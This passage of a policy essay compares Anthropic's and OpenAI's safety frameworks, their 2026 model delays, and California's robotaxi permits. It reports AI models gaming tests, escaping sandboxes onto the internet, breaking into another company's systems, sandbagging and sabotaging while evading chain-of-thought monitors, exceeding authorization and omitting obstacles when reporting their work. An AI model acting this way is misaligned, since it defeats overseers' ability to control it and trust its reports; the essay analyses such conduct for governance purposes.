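Karnofsky gives even more weight to coordination. A working filter needs people in many departments to do work outside their main job. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast. Someone has to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. Companies that sell Claude on their own platforms have to run the same filters. He argues that without an agreed goal, some teams would have cared about the filters and others would not, and the protection would have been weak.

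Anthropic (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in explaining the February rewrite, crediting the policy with stronger safeguards and saying that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at reasonable cost. The company activated that standard for the relevant models in May 2025.

Both accounts come from inside the company, and nobody can observe what an Anthropic with the same staff and the same worries about biological weapons would have done without the policy. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, so he has a stake in their success. But he is blunt about what failed, and he says he is unsure that even the classifiers were worth the effort.

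Some other developers have since built similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy, and it may be right, since it published both the policy and the method. But companies might have built such filters anyway once their models became capable enough in biology. The timing is slightly stronger evidence that the policy had an effect. Anthropic committed to automated detection of catastrophic misuse in 2023, published its plan for the filters in 2024 and had them running in 2025.

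It is less clear which part of the policy prompted the research. The argument for gates relies on the prospect of lost revenue, but Karnofsky describes a different motive. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He doesn't think the old policy made people sacrifice everything else to the safety targets. If he is right, a public target without any condition on release might have produced much the same research. But Anthropic built the first classifiers while its promise to hold back unsafe models was still in force, so we can't tell from this one case how much each motive contributed.

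### A mixed result for security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. According to Karnofsky, the policy set off a concerted effort across the company. Anthropic hired and built up its security capacity faster, paid more attention to the weights, and put a lot of work into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them under these limits, which gives defenders time to notice.

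He considers the extra capacity a clear gain and sees the rest as mixed. He thinks the bandwidth controls were a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack.

Later news is consistent with his worry. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei added that the number was typical of what AI tools were now finding across the industry, so it does not show that Anthropic's security was worse than its competitors' or that the policy was to blame.

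People at Anthropic also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it required protection even against skilled employees with permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, one that required little new work, and he thinks the company probably meets it even without the bandwidth controls.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled part of this question by changing a footnote. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It was probably also relief as defined here, because the company narrowed a requirement just as it had to meet it, and needed no regulator's permission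 to do so.

### Why the next level produced so little

ASL-4 should have been the policy's main test, because its safeguards required technology well beyond what existed. In March 2025 Anthropic described three capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. It would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress in AI.

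Anthropic staff generally understood that the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds would require protecting model weights from government hackers. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. It considers the highest, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by stopping model development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

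The urgency that had produced the classifiers disappeared. In Karnofsky's account, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of money, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Similarly, a developer in the spending model spends nothing on a requirement whose difficulty exceeds the value of release. Karnofsky concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had based its targets on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

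The second problem was that the policy could penalize a developer for assessing its model honestly. An if-then commitment requires safeguards only if a model reaches a threshold, so a developer can satisfy it either by building the safeguards or by concluding that its model has not reached the threshold. A carmaker facing an exhaust limit doesn't have the second option. A developer whose safeguards are ready loses little by declaring the threshold crossed, so it can be cautious, but if the safeguards are years away, the same declaration could stop its business.

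Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Outsiders can check this only in part, because the evidence was often unclear. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

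In May 2025 Anthropic treated this kind of doubt as a reason to activate ASL-3, whose safeguards it had ready. It faced similar doubt over AI R&D-4 in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of its newest models whatever it decided about the threshold, which made a wrong decision less consequential. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later it replaced the whole system and dropped AI R&D-4.

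### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's main reason for the new version is competition. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic took a stricter view in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

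The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and several earlier promises are now recommendations.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers |
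| Security against state hackers | Required at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety argument due at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
| Later safety levels | ASL-4 and above, mostly undefined | Public goals in a Roadmap |

Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to wait. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes that it no longer has a significant lead. The requirement to wait therefore now applies when a delay would hurt Anthropic least, because no competitor is close enough to overtake it.

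"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally combine to make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in the same time.

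Anthropic replaced the old forcing mechanism with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky expects specific and realistic goals to make up for the weaker penalty. He compares this to a runner who does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

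By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" security projects that were among its first goals. It also aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everything the outside participants in its prize contests could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this second goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after the company built an automated system and compared it with contests it had run between April and September. This is research, but no release depended on it. Anthropic also chose a goal that it already had a technical plan for and "moderate confidence" of reaching, and it judged the result itself. Finishing three months early could mean that the incentive worked or that the goal was fairly easy.

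The other new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly available models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is close in form to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But a developer with a safety case must persuade someone before proceeding, whereas Anthropic may publish a finding of high risk and proceed anyway. If Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by pointing to the dangers of other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must approve the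 report.

Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since February. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. None of these changes restored the general promise to pause.

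### The critics and the replies

Many critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argues that people had relied on them when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

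Others had doubted the commitment from early on. A review on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the reviewer did not expect one. Karnofsky partly accepts this criticism, saying that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how people would read it.

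Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was among those on the site who objected to the new version. Another commenter wrote that he had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more troubled that Karnofsky seemed to be giving up responsibility for getting governments to act. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if, as Anthropic says, the obstacle is that no company can realistically stop alone, then Anthropic should be pushing hard for rules that bind everyone, and that its efforts fell short of that.

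Williams and Freund also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have led governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if it concluded that the risk was too high. They worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will drop the promise too, without adopting the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its Roadmap goals. That would have guaranteed some research without making any release conditional on it.

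Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the change. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small, even if it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do.

Karnofsky's replies depend heavily on his view of Anthropic's competitors. He believes some of them would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that in the present political climate a pause would make the company look alarmist and persuade nobody. He says he would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk models if an industry-wide pause were a real alternative. He also expects a company to produce more candid Risk Reports when an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces it to stop. This seems right, but the company would also be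 under less pressure to fix the problems it reports.

Another objection, relayed in Mowshowitz's second post, comes from a commenter called aysja, who thinks it is itself a sign of failure if Anthropic cannot trust its own measurements of the capabilities that might trigger a pause. Outside review could help. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods in a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

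The same post describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings. Amodei defended the company's record with a list of actions that included delaying the release of a model called Mythos and filtering biological content very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices in taking the actions on that list, though he suspects it had little choice in several cases.

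### The delay of late 2026

Anthropic announced in November, shortly before its planned stock-market listing, that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic was willing to announce this at an awkward moment, which would fit Karnofsky's view that a company speaks more freely when the consequences are milder. However, a second-hand account is weak evidence for that view.

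On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur, he announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of that training from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In a CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) instead describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have delayed both training and release.

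In either case, Anthropic made its next step wait for safety work nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six weeks may not be significant by his standard, but Amodei called it substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

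Mathur also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This fits the argument for gates, since people who would have worked on the next model worked on safety during the delay. But Anthropic chose the delay and the transfers together, so a decision by its leaders to give safety more weight could explain both. The same leaders could also end the delay whenever they judged that the company had met its new standards.

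## OpenAI's withheld models in 2026

OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026 and cancelled the release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. No regulator ordered either decision, but OpenAI had a written policy on when to wait, and it published a fairly detailed account of its work during the first delay.

### High and Critical

OpenAI (2026) noted in May that its policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices beyond what the law requires. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

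| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
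| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A High rating mainly means that OpenAI cannot release a model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is similar in scale to a catastrophe in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI must also secure the model during development. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against its unauthorised actions before using it on a large scale inside the company. For self-improvement, a High rating requires only security controls.

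A Critical rating adds a condition on development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet decided which safeguards would be good enough at that level. It was to "halt further development" until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Leaving the standard open kept OpenAI from committing to something impossible, which had been Anthropic's difficulty with its later safety levels, but it also meant OpenAI could later set the standard to match whatever safeguards it had ready.

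An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it released Astra.

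### Four weeks in August

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued other work on the model. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had specified a Critical standard. The company could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that the new requirements were the standard.

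OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). During expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. On 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, OpenAI released Astra with the model's strongest cyber functions restricted.

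### What the delay paid for

Much of the work was on security. OpenAI put stronger barriers around any software that a model writes and runs, cut riskier work off from the internet, and began automating simulated attacks on its own research systems. OpenAI said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra projects had to wait until engineers could move them to the new environments. Safety and alignment projects went first, so for a time the restrictions favoured safety research over other work on the same model.

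OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. As in Anthropic's newer filters, a light check of the model's internal activity picks out suspicious cases, which OpenAI's system then passes to larger automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company later added a similar system for customers who use Astra with tools.

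OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than Sol in several ways. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

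The delay does not account for all of this. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to the data used in pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning. That work must have begun well before August. Four weeks is enough to build barriers, extend monitors and look for jailbreaks, but probably not to invent a new alignment method.

The framework may have had more influence earlier. OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. The PCB makers similarly looked for substitutes before any formal rule, but the growing danger of the models would have given OpenAI a reason to do this work even without the framework.

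OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to catch bad intentions. But Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways of checking alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought, but released Astra without waiting for them.

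OpenAI did not say in its August posts how many people it moved to safety work. *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, reports that a member of OpenAI's agent safety team wrote on X that the past few months had been "hell" for the safety teams and that he had missed his sister's wedding. His account suggests longer hours, but it does not show that OpenAI moved staff from other work, as Anthropic did.

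### The framework or the break-in

OpenAI names both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. Its explanations of particular steps distinguish the two reasons more clearly.

| Step | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident in *Path to Astra*, both in the August post |
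| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | The possible Critical rating |
| Strictest isolation for Astra and cyber work | The possible Critical rating |
| Delaying Astra's release for more safety testing | The possible Critical rating |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a rough comparison. OpenAI rated it High, not Critical, but still extended monitoring to training and evaluation with models of its level, so this monitoring did not depend on the Critical threshold. The additional controls on Astra are the most likely to have resulted from the framework, although OpenAI might have applied its rules less strictly without a recent break-in.

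OpenAI had also paused to do safety research when no threshold required it. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks, in which staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

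### Selling most of the model

OpenAI could still sell Astra to most of its market despite the cyber restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and software developers were due to get the model within days of its launch. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A small group of testers could use the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to give trusted users access later.

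The model in the first section assumed that a developer earns either everything or nothing. If it can instead earn a share s of the full value V by releasing its AI model with one function restricted, research that would make that function safe to sell is worth at most (1 − s)V. This option therefore reduces spending on that research just as a chance s of a waiver would. If the restricted model earns 90% of $1,000m, a developer facing the easy requirement (K = $10m) should spend about $22m on the research instead of $90m. At K = $250m it should spend nothing. The 90% is invented, but OpenAI probably gave up only a small part of Astra's revenue.

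A restriction that works is still better for the public than a waiver, and making one work takes some research. OpenAI had to train the model to refuse, build detectors and look for jailbreaks. It also has a commercial reason to improve these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. But OpenAI can vet more people for access to the advanced functions without learning how to make those functions safe for everyone.

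Restricting user requests does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions on its own, since it could do so during almost any task. OpenAI therefore also needed alignment training and monitoring. The same problem may explain why it withheld the next model altogether.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled the release in late September because the model had become worse in two respects, etnet reports. The company identified these as "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model tells the user what it has done, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, gave Live Science similar reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*.

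These safety failures are also product defects, because a business does not want an agent that takes unapproved actions and then describes its work badly. OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone, and research to fix it would serve both safety and commercial purposes. The cancellation also cost less than withholding a first release would have, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and lost only what the update would have added.

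In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Some of the work may have been paused for longer, since Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training had resumed "only recently". OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company also built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI presents these measures as responses to incidents, so they provide little evidence about the effect of making release conditional on safety.

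GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional work at lower cost, so the company had not spent those weeks on safety alone. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, has a separate page on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the report's main findings. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

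The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the model it cancelled. At best, the extra weeks brought alignment back to roughly the September level, with honest reporting still somewhat worse. Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

### Safety cases before training

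On 28 September, around the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a form of argument that safety-critical industries already used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

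Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would be held accountable for it in their performance reviews. This would give individuals at the company a stake in safety work, which Karnofsky found hard to achieve at Anthropic without a shared target.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Some of them, such as keeping records that an agent cannot alter, need only known techniques. Others call for research:

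- Developers must stop rewarding models that cheat on their training tasks, which means finding the cheating first. This would also make models more useful, so the safety and capability benefits are hard to separate.
- They should measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if a score crosses a set limit. Choosing that limit requires knowing how far test awareness distorts the other results.
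- They need monitors that catch nearly all dangerous actions, even as models get better at hiding their reasoning.
- They should use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the systems meant to contain it, after checking that this is itself safe.

A safety case for release can rely on tests of the finished model, but a safety case for training must also predict how the model will change with more training. To make that prediction, developers would probably have to learn how well results from earlier versions apply to later ones.

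By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. The reviewers still work for OpenAI, which has a financial interest in releasing its models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, then proposed extending the idea to their competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes their plan for shared limits on capability. A company could take a model past a limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position and that it could not know whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. The plan leaves open who would enforce the limits.

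It would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the safeguard criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If that condition were binding, release would depend on the ability to monitor models, which got worse with GPT-6 Astra and again, in some tests, with GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which OpenAI released.

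## Driverless-car permits in California

Under California law, a company needs approval from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in driverless taxis. The software that drives the taxis is an AI product, as are the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but those two companies decide for themselves when a model is ready to sell.

### The permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has regulated self-driving cars on California's public roads since 2014. Once a company has a DMV permit, it can apply to carry passengers through the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses commercial passenger carriers. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal by one of its commissioners, describes how the two agencies' permits relate.

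| Agency | Permit | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Testing with a safety driver | Trained drivers and insurance |
| DMV | Testing without a driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| DMV | Deployment | 50,000 test miles without a driver |
| CPUC | Pilot, with or without a driver | The matching DMV permit; no fares |
| CPUC | Deployment, with or without a driver | DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan; commissioners vote on driverless service |

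The mileage requirements come from DMV rules adopted on 28 April 2026. According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, and companies must also submit "a structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations.

The safety case matters more than the mileage. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have roughly an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Under the rule of three, which is used in drug trials, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the true rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

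Needing approval from two agencies can slow a company down. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo in November 2025, including San Diego, but that Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval there. Waymo expanded into San Diego in August 2026. A CPUC review can take months. A letter from CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo request on 14 August, after the company had filed it in January and supplemented it in May.

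The April rules also deal with problems that crash statistics miss, such as cars that block ambulances. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. Companies must also report the miles their cars drive. The DMV had planned to require permits for remote assistants, who advise a car without driving it, but Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the final rules require only a driving licence.

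Some of the CPUC's waivers are harmless. It has excused Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from inspection rules for windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors, because Zoox's vehicle has neither. The September proposal would make such exemptions unnecessary.

### How Waymo makes its case

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022. The CPUC approved its paid driverless service in San Francisco in August 2023, and a court later upheld the decision, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

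Waymo published a framework for its safety case in 2023, three years before the DMV's new rules required one. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the method. Engineers divide the system into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. They identify the hazards in each layer and decide in advance what result would be acceptable. The credibility of the safety case's argument and evidence is then assessed separately. After launch, engineers compare their predictions with what happens on the road.

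Part of the evidence comes from simulations that compare Waymo's software with an attentive human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger, with reaction times and evasive manoeuvres based on human data. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, and the simulator runs both the software and the model driver. The software passes if, across groups of similar scenarios, it does at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries.

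This is a demanding standard, since no real driver is always attentive. The model driver also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, almost half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers added situations that were rare in its earlier suburban service, such as a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The software met the standard. To check the simulator, engineers repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on occasions when a test driver had taken over, and added more scenarios after finding that 106 of the collisions involved situations missing from their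 collection.

All six authors worked for Waymo, which chose the scenarios, built the simulator and set the pass mark. Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result does not predict a crash rate. The scenarios also test only how the car reacts to other people's surprising actions, so finding mistakes the car makes on its own requires other methods.

### What the crash data show

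Waymo's employees have also compared the cars' crash record with that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to police. All seven authors had Waymo addresses. Six of them wrote the follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Both studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

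The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are rough calculations based on those counts, and they treat the human rate as exact. Deaths are too few to compare separately.

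The human benchmark here is much easier to beat than the model driver in the simulation. It is the average for everyone driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo uses this average to measure the effect of replacing ordinary driving, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also adjusts the average for the parts of each city where its cars spend the most time.

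Many minor injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using a harder benchmark of human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

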